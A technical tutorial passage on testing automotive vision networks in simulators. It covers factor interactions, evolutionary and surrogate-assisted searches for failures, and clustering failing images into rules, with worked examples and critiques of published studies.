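Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the example, turning the head from 0 to 75 degrees raises the failure rate by 2 points in frontal light, from 1 to 3 per cent, and by 39 points in side light, from 2 to 41 per cent. The interaction is the difference between these two rises, 37 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 29 to 45. The expected failure rate at 75 degrees in side light would have been 4 per cent if the two effects had added and 6 per cent if they had multiplied.

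Measuring how two factors interact requires the failure rates for all four cases: neither factor, each factor alone, and both together. Testers often compare a high failure rate in a difficult scene only with the easy baseline, which does not show whether the combination caused the failures or one factor would have been enough.

The comparison is more precise if the script uses the same 200 faces and gaze directions in all four cells, so that each image has a counterpart that differs only in the factor under test. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this with whole drives in CARLA, using 100 pairs of routes that share the location and traffic and differ in one planned change. Recorded drives seldom come in such pairs. In the nuScenes collection, for example, the rain and clear scenes also differ in location and traffic (*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the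 Intended Functionality Analysis*, 2026).

How well a simulation matches reality can depend on a combination of image conditions. *Digitally Prototype Your Eye Tracker* degraded synthetic and real eye images in the same ways and compared the effect on gaze error. With added noise, the synthetic and real trends had a correlation of about 0.95 at normal brightness, but at most 0.12 at five times that brightness. A tester who checked noise only at normal brightness would have trusted the simulated results for bright images too much.

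### How averages hide a region

A chart of failures against one parameter averages over all the others. In the example, the worst cell at 75 degrees of yaw has a failure rate of 41 per cent, but the average over the four lighting angles is 15 per cent. The average over the whole table is 5.2 per cent. With more parameters, the failure region makes up a smaller share of each average, and its effect can become too small to notice.

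Averaging over one parameter can completely hide the effect of another. For example, a network might fail on 41 per cent of images when the head turns away from the lamp and on 1 per cent when it turns towards it. Averaged over left and right head turns, the failure rate is 21 per cent whether the lamp is on the left or the right, so the side of the lamp appears not to matter.

A cell can also hide a failure region, because it averages over every parameter the table does not show. The 6 failures in 200 for a turned head might all come from one of eight face models with 25 images each. The network would then be wrong on 24 per cent of that face's images and on none of the others. Testers should therefore check each important cell against the remaining parameters, starting with the face model. With 13 parameters, this soon becomes too much to do by eye, and a later section describes methods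 that derive rules for the region automatically.

### Rotating buses and fire engines

In an early large sweep of object positions and angles, *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier from Google, on rendered images of 30 3D objects, 20 of them vehicles. The network classified 83 per cent of the images correctly when each object was shown in 36 ordinary views, at 12 yaw angles and three distances. When the researchers rotated the objects to random angles and moved them to random places in the camera's view, it classified only 3.09 per cent of the images correctly for the median object.

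They also changed one parameter at a time, but from 100 baseline positions per object that the network had classified correctly. The median failure rate was 42 per cent after a random sideways shift, 69 per cent after a change of yaw, and 83 per cent after a change of pitch (tilting the object forwards or backwards). The new pitch values covered the full 360 degrees, so most of them put the object in a position that a road vehicle reaches only in a serious accident. But small changes could also cause failures. In the median case, the smallest change of pitch that did so was about 8 degrees.

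Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random sweep in bright, medium and dark light and found little difference in accuracy. The median gap between an object's best and worst lighting was 2.29 percentage points. They conclude that accuracy is low in any light. Light may still affect the network more than this gap suggests, because the network was right on only 3 per cent of images and its accuracy could hardly fall further. A test of lighting should use positions in which the network usually succeeds.

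### Weather, sun and a half-hidden stop sign

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, used CARLA to simulate a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. It tested every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four cases ranging from a fully visible sign to a heavily obscured one, for a total of 3^5 × 4, or 972, runs. Five object detectors processed the images, and their average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

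Fog and a low sun did the most harm among the weather and light settings, especially together. In the case studies, a single obstruction also had a large effect. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, the average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only when the car was within 13.55 metres. With the ambulance, heavy rain and some cloud, it passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the late detection to the combination of rain and ambulance, but the ambulance alone had already delayed it by at least 12 metres, and the bad weather added only about two. Measuring any interaction between rain and ambulance would also require runs with the same rain and no ambulance, which are in the grid but not among the case studies.

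Two choices in the analysis make the map harder to use. First, the heatmaps show the standard deviation of the confidence, because Vassilev and colleagues treat unstable confidence as a sign of trouble. But the standard deviation is also low when every detector misses the sign, as they point out, so the worst cells can look harmless. A map of failure rates avoids this. Second, the limit stayed at 25.55 metres in every run, although their formula gives 50.7 metres for wet asphalt. A car that recognised the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would pass the test but might be unable to stop in time.

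A further 1,056 runs used finer steps and more kinds of obstruction, such as trees and graffiti. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues call the full grid a fundamental limitation of their design, because it kept them from testing more factors or finer steps. They recommend random sampling or a guided search instead.

### What the map measures

The map shows failure rates over the parameter values the tester chose, not over real driving. In the invented example, the network fails on 5.2 per cent of all images, but it would have failed on 1.5 per cent (37 of 2,400) if the tester had stopped at a yaw of 30 degrees. The choice of views also explains why Alcorn and colleagues found Inception-v3 right on 83 per cent of ordinary views but about 3 per cent of random ones. Neither figure is the accuracy a driver would experience, because buses are seldom upside down and a real road has more variety than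 36 views.

The failure rate depends as much on how the tester picks the images as on the parameter ranges. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, tested a traffic-sign classifier on images from a trained image generator. The classifier failed on 7.8 per cent of randomly drawn images and on 75.9 per cent of those that a search had made difficult. A failure rate can't be interpreted without the ranges and the sampling method, so a tester should print both next to the map. To estimate how often the network would fail on the road, the tester also has to weight each cell by exposure, which a later section explains.

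The parameters can also distort the map of failures, because they simplify what happens on the road. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) proposes simulating a traffic scenario twice, once without reducing it to parameters and once from the parameters alone, and comparing the outcomes. If the outcomes differ, the parameters have left out something that matters, and a finer sweep over the same parameters will not capture it.

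## Searching for failures when a full sweep is too large

Random sampling rarely finds failures that depend on many parameters at once. Search-based testing is meant to find them with fewer images. An optimiser selects the images on which the network came closest to failing, and the simulator renders more like them.

### How an evolutionary search works

The usual optimiser is an evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate is a vector of simulator parameters. For each one, the script renders the image, runs the network and calculates the fitness, a measure of how close the network came to failing. For a gaze network, the fitness can be the error in degrees. For a classifier, it can be based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, so scores of 0.55 and 0.40 are closer to a failure than 0.90 and 0.05.

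A plain pass or fail makes a poor fitness value because nearly all the early candidates pass, and the optimiser cannot rank them. Suppose the error limit is 5 degrees and the search starts with these four invented candidates:

| Candidate | Yaw | Lighting angle | Gaze error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50° | 20° | 3.8° |
| B | 20° | 55° | 3.1° |
| C | 10° | 10° | 1.0° |
| D | 30° | 15° | 1.4° |

All four pass, but A and B have the largest errors, so the selection step makes them parents. Crossover combines their values. A child with A's yaw (50 degrees) and B's lighting angle (55 degrees) has an error of 4.7 degrees. Mutation then changes a value at random, say the yaw from 50 to 63 degrees, and the error rises to 7.5 degrees, which is a failure. The algorithm repeats these steps for each generation until time runs out.

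The search succeeded here because a turned head and side light each raised the error a little on their own. If the error had stayed at 1 degree until both conditions were met, the fitness would not have guided the optimiser, which would have done no better than random sampling.

*In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a network that locates boxes for a robot arm. The vector holds two coordinates and a rotation angle for each box, plus the brightness of the scene, so four boxes need 13 numbers. The fitness is a weighted sum of the largest position error and the largest rotation error. Crossover cuts two vectors at a random point and swaps the ends. A child whose boxes overlap gets a low fitness and drops out. The search found 25 to 50 per cent more failures than random generation.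 This gain is modest, perhaps because failures were common, with the arm failing in 31 per cent of the generated tests.

### Two objectives and many

Some tests have several fitness values, as when a tester wants images with large errors at both an eye corner and a mouth corner. If the script added the two errors, the search could concentrate on whichever is easier to increase. NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, keeps them separate and compares candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

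| Candidate | Error at eye corner (pixels) | Error at mouth corner (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 5 |

C dominates D because both of C's errors are larger. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so these three form the first front and D goes into the second. This step is called non-dominated sorting. NSGA-II fills the next generation front by front, so if there are three places, A, B and C get them.

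If D's errors were 1 and 9 pixels instead, all four candidates would be in the first front, and NSGA-II would choose between them by crowding distance. For each objective, it sorts the candidates and divides the gap between a candidate's two neighbours by the full range. The candidate's crowding distance is the sum of the results. B lies between A and C, so its distance is (9 − 4)/8 + (6 − 1)/8 = 1.25. C lies between B and D, so its distance is (8 − 1)/8 + (9 − 2)/8 = 1.75. A and D are at the ends and get an infinite distance. B's errors are much like A's, so it has the smallest distance and drops out.

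Crowding distance is calculated from errors rather than parameters, so two images with similar errors count as crowded even if one shows a turned head in side light and the other a face seen from below. A tester who wants varied conditions has to reward that variety separately.

Dominance becomes less useful as objectives are added. If the objectives are independent, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is one in two with two objectives, one in 16 with five, and about one in 67 million with 27. With that many objectives, almost every candidate ends up in the first front. Errors at neighbouring key-points tend to rise together, so real cases are less extreme, but Ul Haq and colleagues note that NSGA-II does not scale well beyond three objectives.

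For their test of a key-point network, they wanted at least one image for each key-point in which the network placed it badly wrong, and again did not need a balanced compromise between objectives. MOSA, a many-objective algorithm from software testing, suits this aim. For each key-point still without such an image, it favours the candidate image with the largest error at that point. When an error exceeds the limit, MOSA archives the image and stops searching for that key-point. Separate searches for each key-point would waste time, because every image gives errors for all the visible key-points, and some key-points may never go badly wrong however long the search runs.

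### The facial key-point experiment

IEE had trained its key-point network on 18,120 synthetic images of 256 by 256 pixels. On another 2,738 synthetic images, the network's mean error, normalised by the size of the face, was 0.018, well below the limit of 0.05 for a severe error.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared random generation with MOSA and three related algorithms, in a search that could change three head angles and choose among ten face models. FITEST works like MOSA but shrinks the population as fewer key-points remain. MOSA+ and FITEST+ change the crossover step so that children stay closer to parents that do well on the remaining key-points. Each algorithm ran 20 times, for two hours each time. Five of the MOSA+ runs together produced 3,854 images, or about 770 per run.

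Random generation caused severe errors at 41 per cent of the key-points on average, or about 11 of the 27. The searches averaged more than 93 per cent, or about 25 key-points, and every search except FITEST reached all 27 in at least one run. MOSA did significantly better than FITEST, which suggests that a shrinking population explores too little. The changes to crossover made no significant difference.

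The 93 per cent is a share of key-points, not images, and a key-point is counted if it has even one severe error. The figure also includes errors in deep shadow, which may be unavoidable.

The result for random generation shows that many of these errors are rare. If a key-point went badly wrong in 0.3 per cent of random images, a run of 770 images would include at least one case about 90 per cent of the time. Random generation found such errors for only 41 per cent of the key-points. If its runs also had about 770 images, more than half of the key-points must go badly wrong in fewer than 0.3 per cent of random images. An ordinary test set could easily miss these errors, and the average of 0.018 did not reveal them.

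Ul Haq and colleagues suggest two causes for the worst errors. One of the worst key-points may have appeared in too few training images. It was visible in only 79 per cent of them, compared with 84 per cent for its counterpart on the other side of the face. Four others were on the mouth and were visible in more than 92 per cent of the training images, but mouths open and close, and mouth shape varied more between the face models than the shape of any other feature. The explanation for the mouth is more convincing, because a gap of five percentage points is small. Retraining the network with more images of the affected key-points would test both explanations, but Ul Haq and colleagues left that to later work. After tests of earlier versions, IEE had added training images from more face models and doubled the number of hidden layers.

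### Predicting results to save simulations

At six seconds per image, a two-hour search can try hundreds of candidates. If each candidate takes several minutes, as in many driving simulations, the search may complete only a few generations. A surrogate model quickly predicts a candidate's approximate fitness from its parameters, so the tester can run the simulator only for the promising candidates.

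Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, tested a surrogate-assisted search in CARLA on a driving system with six safety requirements, such as avoiding pedestrians. Each scenario took five to ten minutes to simulate. Their method, SAMOTA, first simulates a few scenarios and uses the results to train surrogates that predict the fitness values of other scenarios. It then runs an evolutionary search using only the surrogates and simulates the most promising scenario for each requirement that the system has not yet violated. It also simulates the scenario whose prediction is least certain. SAMOTA measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of three types of surrogate differ. If they predict fitness values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 for the same scenario, the largest difference is 0.6. Simulating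 that scenario would improve the surrogates more than simulating one for which their predictions match. A second search, with surrogates trained only on groups of similar high-scoring scenarios, refines the best results. SAMOTA adds all the new results to its data, retrains the surrogates and repeats both searches.

In two hours, SAMOTA ran more than 800 generations, while MOSA and FITEST, which simulated every candidate, ran about five. SAMOTA found violations of significantly more requirements than either. With so few generations, MOSA and FITEST were not significantly better than random generation, although both had clearly beaten it in the key-point experiment. Before choosing an evolutionary search, it helps to work out how many generations the available time allows.

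The surrogates need data before they help. When SAMOTA started without any, it was behind MOSA for the first 40 minutes. Starting it with earlier results removed this delay, but the advantage over an empty start disappeared after 80 minutes. In an earlier part of the study, one such starting set contained 587 scenarios. Simulating them at five to ten minutes each would take 49 to 98 hours, so a starting set makes sense only if the results already exist. Surrogates may be unnecessary for a team that renders a face in six seconds, but they could help with IEE-Humans, which takes 100 seconds per image.

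A simpler simulator can also save time. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether a fast and a slow simulator will agree on the outcome of a driving scenario. If the classifier predicts agreement, the scenario runs in the fast one. Compared with running everything in the slow simulator, this method found 2.1 times as many failures that the slow simulator confirmed, with 31 per cent fewer slow runs. It also found 1.6 times as many as surrogate-assisted testing. However, the fast simulators gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles, so those runs did not test perception. To test a perception network this way, the fast simulator would have to produce images too.

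### How a search distorts the picture

A search produces many images from the regions it has already found. In the key-point experiment, the largest errors at one mouth key-point occurred on one face model within narrow ranges of all three head angles. If the parameters were drawn evenly, about one image in 12,500 would meet these conditions. The analysis of the five MOSA+ runs required at least 40 images for each group it reported, so at least 40 of the 3,854 images came from this region. The same number of randomly generated images would probably have included none. This concentration makes the search effective, but it leaves fewer images for regions the search has not found.

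The number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of their variety. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, repeated an earlier comparison between NSGA-II and a version that uses decision trees to steer the search towards regions with many failures. In a simulation of automated parking, the version with decision trees found 1,733 distinct critical scenarios and plain NSGA-II found 639. In the original study, on emergency braking, the numbers were 731 and 411. But two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in a single input value, so moving a pedestrian slightly to one side could produce a new scenario. Nejati and colleagues point out that such scenarios may show essentially the same failure.

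Testers can spread out the search by removing near-duplicates, as Humeniuk and colleagues do. They measure similarity with cosine distance, which compares the proportions between the values and ignores their size, so a candidate with yaw and lighting angles of 10 degrees each counts as identical to one with 50 degrees each. A safer measure is the Euclidean distance between the vectors after dividing each parameter by its range. Another option is MAP-Elites, the algorithm used in *Two is Better Than One* (2023). It divides the conditions into cells and keeps the best candidate in each, so candidates from a very successful region cannot displace those from other regions.

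An optimiser also exploits faults in the simulator or the fitness function. If the eyelid cuts through the eyeball at certain head angles, the gaze error may be large at those angles, and the search will keep returning to them. Nejati and colleagues report a similar problem from their earlier work on emergency braking, where some critical scenarios showed a pedestrian walking into the side of the car. For the replication, they changed the fitness function to penalise such cases. A tester should look at the worst images after the first few generations, correct any fault and restart the search. DESIGNATE, covered in a later section, makes the simulated images more realistic during the search.

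The share of failing images in a search depends on where the search samples, so it does not estimate the network's failure rate. In the invented sweep in the previous section, the two worst cells had a combined failure rate of 32 per cent, the remaining cells 2.75 per cent and the whole table 5.2 per cent. If a search of the same network put 800 of 1,000 images into the two worst cells, it would find about 262 failures, or 26 per cent. The share would rise further if the search stayed there longer. The tester cannot correct the figure afterwards by weighting the images, because an evolutionary search does not produce them with known probabilities.

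Comparing two versions of a network is difficult for the same reason. If the tester runs the new version on saved images that the old version failed on, the new version has an unfair advantage, because the search selected those images to make the old version fail. If each version gets its own search, the results also depend on chance. A fair comparison runs both versions on the same random sample and repeats each search several times.

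### Choosing between a sweep and a search

With two or three parameters and fast rendering, a grid is usually the better choice, because it also shows where the network works. With more parameters, a random or Latin hypercube sample is a sensible start. If 1,000 images produce 50 failures under various conditions, engineers already have plenty to investigate. A search is worthwhile if the sample contains few failures, the errors change gradually with the parameters, and there is time for many generations.

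*Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) compared ten ways of generating varied test data. Hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that improve the result, worked best, but random sampling was surprisingly effective. The paper therefore warns against choosing a genetic algorithm by default. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated the evaluation of MORLOT, which combines many-objective search with reinforcement learning, and could not confirm its published advantage over random generation. Testers should give random generation as much time as the search and report both results.

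The two approaches also work well together. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a method by Goss and Akbaş that explores the conditions broadly and then refines the search around the failures. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) alternates between the two. After each round of genetic search, a classifier predicts where the failures lie, and the script draws 30 random samples from that region.

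For example, at six seconds per image, a ten-hour night is enough for 6,000 images. The tester could use 2,000 as a random sample to estimate the overall failure rate for the chosen ranges. The images with the largest errors then become the first generation of a search that uses another 3,000. The last 1,000 are new random images from inside and just outside the regions that the search found. If 500 of these fall inside one region and the network fails on 160 of them, the failure rate there is 32 per cent, and the Wilson interval applies again because the search did not choose these images.

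To draw that last sample, the tester needs to know the region's boundaries, which a list of failing images does not show. SEDE, the method in the 2022 paper by Fahmy and colleagues, also uses a search to find these boundaries, generating more images that resemble the failing ones.

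## Turning failing images into a description of the failure region

A large test can produce thousands of failing images, such as the 5,371 from the gaze classifier. A safety engineer can do little with them until someone works out what they have in common. The engineer needs a condition, such as "the head turns more than 60 degrees and the light comes from above 45 degrees", to estimate how often it occurs and how much harm a wrong output would do. The car safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 require manufacturers to identify the situations in which a system might be unsafe and to plan countermeasures.

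Some failure conditions are more harmful than others. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that looks for unattended children and misjudges child seats with a bag in them. Bags in child seats may be very common, but the mistake only causes a false alarm. If a network gets the driver's gaze direction wrong, however, the car could fail to detect that the driver is looking away from the road.

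If the failing images come from a simulator, the tester has each image's parameter values and can run a rule-learning program on them directly. Real images come without these values, so engineers usually inspect them by eye, and may notice that the head is turned in every image but overlook the angle of the light. The methods in this section first sort the failing images into groups, and one method then uses a simulator to describe each group.

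### Grouping images by the neurons behind the error

HUDD (Fahmy et al., 2020) groups failing images by which neurons contributed most to the wrong output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the chosen class and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and two neurons below it contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The relevance values of a layer form a heatmap.

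HUDD clusters the failing images separately for each layer of the network, using the Euclidean distance between every pair of heatmaps. Each image starts as its own cluster, and HUDD repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variation. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely makes them tighter. It then keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. Inner layers can work better than the image itself because they tend to leave out irrelevant details such as the background.

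For the gaze classifier, HUDD produced 16 clusters. An engineer who looks at five images from each cluster sees 80 images, or 1.5 per cent of the failures. Attaoui and colleagues mention a later user study in which five random images per cluster were enough for an analyst to identify the cause. The reduction was smaller for the key-point network. Fahmy and colleagues clustered its failures separately for each part of the face and obtained 71 clusters, so five images from each would be 23 per cent of the failures.

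To check the clusters, Fahmy and colleagues listed parameter values near which they expected errors, such as the borders between gaze classes. They counted a cluster as explained if one of these parameters had at most half its usual variance within the cluster and an average close to a listed value. This was true of 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 15 of 17 head-pose clusters and 8 of 14 clusters from a drowsiness network.

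However, their definition of "close" was generous, covering anything within a quarter of the distance between two listed values (about 11 degrees for gaze angles). Half of all gaze angles are that close to a border, so a cluster unrelated to the borders would have an even chance of meeting this condition.

A count by Attaoui and colleagues is more convincing. By the same definition, 4,766 of the 5,371 failing gaze images (89 per cent) were close to a border, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The borders therefore matter for the gaze network. For the head-pose network, 715 of the 1,580 failing images matched none of the listed values.

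### Grouping images by appearance

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which a company that buys a finished network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces SAFE, which works from the images alone. SAFE uses VGG-16, a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, to turn each failing image into 512 numbers that describe its visual features. Principal component analysis then compresses these to 256 while keeping as much of the variation as possible.

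DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, finds places where many images lie close together. Its two settings are the greatest distance at which two images count as neighbours and the number of neighbours an image needs to be a core point. Clusters grow from one core point to the next, so they can have any shape. An image counts as noise if it has too few neighbours and none of them is a core point. For the 1,580 head-pose failures, SAFE set the distance to 0.9 and the number of neighbours to nine, and found 20 clusters.

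DBSCAN can treat rare failures as noise. In one example, ten images showing the eye in an unusual position formed a cluster, but DBSCAN would have discarded them if the minimum cluster size had been above ten. A tester should therefore look through the noise images too.

Attaoui and colleagues describe shrinking images from 640 by 480 pixels to 224 by 224 with the reshape function of NumPy, a Python library. That function only rearranges the values in an array and can't reduce their number, so a tester repeating the method needs a resizing function instead.

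### Scoring the clusters against known causes

Such clusters are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the true cause of every failure. Attaoui and colleagues therefore created failures with known causes to compare 99 clustering pipelines. They altered images that a network had classified correctly so that the network failed, for example by drawing a mask or sunglasses on the face, adding blur or noise, or darkening the image. They then mixed these images with ordinary failures. The head-pose set had 90 images for each of eight added causes, plus 90 ordinary failures.

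They scored each pipeline on purity and coverage. Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common added cause, so a cluster of 50 images with 45 masks has a purity of 90 per cent. A cause is covered if it makes up the majority of at least one cluster. The best pipelines had an average purity of 94.3 per cent and covered 96.7 per cent of the causes. These pipelines also worked when a cause accounted for less than 10 per cent of the failures. The top pipeline extracted features with a pre-trained network, compressed them with UMAP, which keeps similar images close together, and clustered them with DBSCAN.

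These scores probably overstate how well the method works. A white mask or heavy blur changes an image far more than a gaze angle near a class border does, so it is easier to group by appearance. The scores also exclude clusters with no altered images. Attaoui and colleagues ran a separate test on three networks with causes defined by simulator parameters, such as a head angle near a class border. They treat it as a supplement because they could not identify all the causes that way, and the figures of 94.3 and 96.7 per cent do not come from it.

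The network may have failed for different reasons even on images in a pure cluster. SAFE may group images because they show the same face. HUDD's heatmaps are closer to the network's processing, but they show which neurons mattered and not why. For example, an eye in deep shadow and a closed eye might both make a gaze network rely on the eyebrow and so produce similar heatmaps. Better lighting might fix the first problem, but the second needs a new output class.

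### From real failures to simulator parameters

Fahmy and colleagues' SEDE starts from real images on which the network failed and clusters them with HUDD. Each cluster's radius is the distance from its most central image to its furthest member. A simulated image belongs to the cluster if its heatmap is within one radius of the central image's. SEDE then runs three searches per cluster.

The first search looks for 25 varied simulated images that belong to the cluster, whether or not the network fails on them. It uses the PaiR algorithm, where lower fitness is better. The fitness of an image outside the cluster is its distance from the centre divided by the radius, so a distance of 0.25 with a radius of 0.10 gives 2.5. The fitness of an image inside the cluster is its similarity to the nearest other image in the set, which is at most 1. Images inside the cluster therefore always score better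 than those outside, and among those inside, varied images score better than near-duplicates.

Without this variety, the search might produce 25 people who all happen to have blue eyes, and the rule might then wrongly include eye colour as a condition for failure. The published formula for PaiR uses cosine similarity where it needs a distance, so if implemented as written, it would reward near-duplicates.

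For each of the 25 images, the second search looks for an image that has similar parameter values, belongs to the same cluster and makes the network fail. It uses a version of NSGA-II modified to keep the best candidate for each one. Among candidates that pass, the fitness function favours those the network is least certain about.

For each failing image, the third search looks for a passing image that is as similar as possible. If the network fails with the head at 52 degrees and passes at 49, with everything else almost the same, the border must lie between the two. The passing image may lie outside the cluster, because some clusters contain only failures.

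The three searches took an average of 80 hours per cluster with IEE-Faces and 400 hours with the slower IEE-Humans. At that rate, searching the 11 clusters of the network trained on IEE-Humans would take one machine about six months.

### A learned rule

The failing and passing images now have known parameter values, and PART, a rule-learning algorithm, looks for conditions that separate them. It builds a partial decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most images into a rule, removes those images and starts again with the rest. Fahmy and colleagues give this example for a head-pose network:

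| Line | Condition | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yaw above 50.34° | Failure |
| 2 | Yaw below 13.34° | Correct |
| 3 | Sideways tilt above 60° and yaw above 30° | Failure |
| 4 | Sideways tilt of 60° or less | Correct |
| 5 | Everything else | Failure |

The first line that fits an image decides the prediction. For a head with a yaw of 40 degrees and a tilt of 20, that is line 4, so the rule predicts a correct output. With a yaw of 20 degrees and a tilt of 65, only line 5 fits, and the rule predicts a failure.

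The list can be simplified. If the tilt is above 60 degrees and the yaw is between 13.34 and 50.34, either line 3 or line 5 predicts a failure, so the 30-degree limit makes no difference. The network is therefore expected to fail if the yaw is above 50.34 degrees, or if the yaw is at least 13.34 degrees and the tilt is above 60. A tester should simplify the rule this way before giving it to a safety engineer. The tester should also round the limits to whole degrees, because a few dozen images can't locate a border to a hundredth of a degree.

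PART leaves out any parameter that has the same range in failing and passing images. In the example, the head looks up by more than 10 degrees in both groups, so PART leaves this out. SEDE therefore adds the lowest and highest values of each missing parameter among the failing images, which gives the further condition that the head looks up by more than 10 degrees. This condition describes where the images came from, but it is not evidence that looking up contributes to the failures, since the passing images share it.

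The added limits also make the region too small. Suppose a parameter has no effect on the failures and the 25 failing images are spread evenly over its range. On average, their lowest and highest values enclose 92 per cent of that range. With ten such parameters, the limits together enclose about 45 per cent of the true failure region.

### What the SEDE experiments found

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two head-pose networks, one trained with IEE-Faces and one with IEE-Humans, and on a key-point network trained with IEE-Faces. They had fine-tuned all three on real images. The failing images that SEDE started from came from 1,000 real test images for the key-point network and 500 for the head-pose networks, and all 500 showed the same person. The three searches produced simulated images, and Fahmy and colleagues also used simulated images to check the rules.

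HUDD sorted the real failures into 31 clusters. PaiR found simulated images for 27 of them, compared with 23 for plain NSGA-II and 26 for DeepNSGA-II, a version designed to produce varied results. For one of the 27 clusters, the second search found no failing images, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. The other 26 clusters each got a rule.

For each rule, Fahmy and colleagues rendered 500 new images with random parameter values inside the region the rule describes. They then compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on random simulated images.

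| Network | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy inside the described regions |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Key-points, IEE-Faces | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

The paper's claim that accuracy falls by up to 80 per cent comes from the largest drop, from 87.0 to 6.2 per cent. Accuracy was significantly lower in 25 of the 26 regions, but many of the drops were much smaller. The two head-pose networks failed on more than half of the images in only six of their 17 regions. A useful rule can therefore still cover many images that the network gets right.

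The networks' accuracy also differed greatly between real and simulated images. The key-point network was right on 80 per cent of the real test images but only 43 per cent of the simulated ones. The head-pose networks were right on about 51 per cent of real images and over 85 per cent of simulated ones. An accurate description of where a network fails in the simulator may therefore be of little use for predicting where it fails with real drivers, even though the search began with real failures.

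### How a rule can name the wrong cause

A rule can contain only the simulator's parameters. The jewellery cluster produced no rule, so this limitation was visible, but a misleading rule would be worse. Suppose the real failures come from glasses that reflect the camera's lamp. IEE-Faces has no glasses, but the search might find faces in harsh light whose heatmaps look similar. The rule would then wrongly give the lamp's position as the cause. New simulated images would appear to confirm the rule, because the network does fail on them.

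Fahmy and colleagues report that SEDE's images were on average 25 to 81 per cent closer to the centres of their clusters than random failing simulated images. But SEDE searches for images close to the centre, so this result does not show that the real and simulated images fail for the same reason. Comparing a cluster's real and simulated images side by side helps to check this. If most people in the real images wear glasses and nobody in the simulated ones does, the rule needs a test with real drivers before anyone relies on it.

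Another problem arises when two parameters change together. Suppose the head turns more than 50 degrees and the lamp is low in all the failing images, and neither is true in any passing image. A rule about the head and a rule about the lamp would then separate the two groups equally well, and PART could pick the wrong one. SEDE reduces this risk by pairing each failing image with a similar passing one, but the two may still differ in several parameters. To find out which parameter matters, the tester can render all four combinations of head angle and lamp height with the same faces.

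### Checking a rule on new images

A rule will usually fit the images it came from, so the tester needs new ones to check it. Suppose the rule says that a gaze network fails when yaw exceeds 60 degrees and the lighting angle exceeds 45. Over the ranges of the invented sweep, this region covers 5 per cent of the tested conditions. The tester renders 500 random images inside it and 500 random images from everywhere else, preferably with faces that played no part in finding the rule. The results here are invented:

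| Sample | Failures out of 500 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 190 | 38% |
| Everywhere else | 15 | 3% |

The rule identifies a real failure region, since the Wilson interval for the failure rate inside it runs from 34 to 42 per cent, far above the rate elsewhere. But the region is small, so it contributes only 1.9 percentage points to the overall failure rate (5 per cent of 38), while the rest contributes 2.85 (95 per cent of 3). About 60 per cent of all failures therefore happen outside the region and would remain if engineers fixed only the described problem.

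The tester should also check whether each part of the rule is necessary. This takes two extra samples, one with yaw above 60 degrees and the light below 45, and the other with yaw below 60 and the light above 45. If the network still fails on 37 per cent of images in the first sample, the light makes hardly any difference and the tester should drop that condition. Fahmy and colleagues could not have detected an unnecessary condition this way, because they compared each region only with random images from the whole range, and a rule with an unnecessary condition can pass that test.

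Testing more images just outside each limit shows whether the limit is in the right place. If the failure rate is 35 per cent at yaw angles between 50 and 60 degrees, the failure region extends beyond the rule's limit. The tester can then move the limit, but has to check the new rule on another set of images, because the last set was used to choose it.

A rule that passes these checks is accurate for the simulator. Later sections explain how to test it on real images and how to estimate exposure.

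### Retraining on the failures

Once engineers know where a network fails, they can train it on more images from that region. HUDD searches a large set of new, unlabelled images and selects those with heatmaps close to the failure clusters, so engineers label only these. For the gaze network, it selected about 1,600 of 72,500 images.

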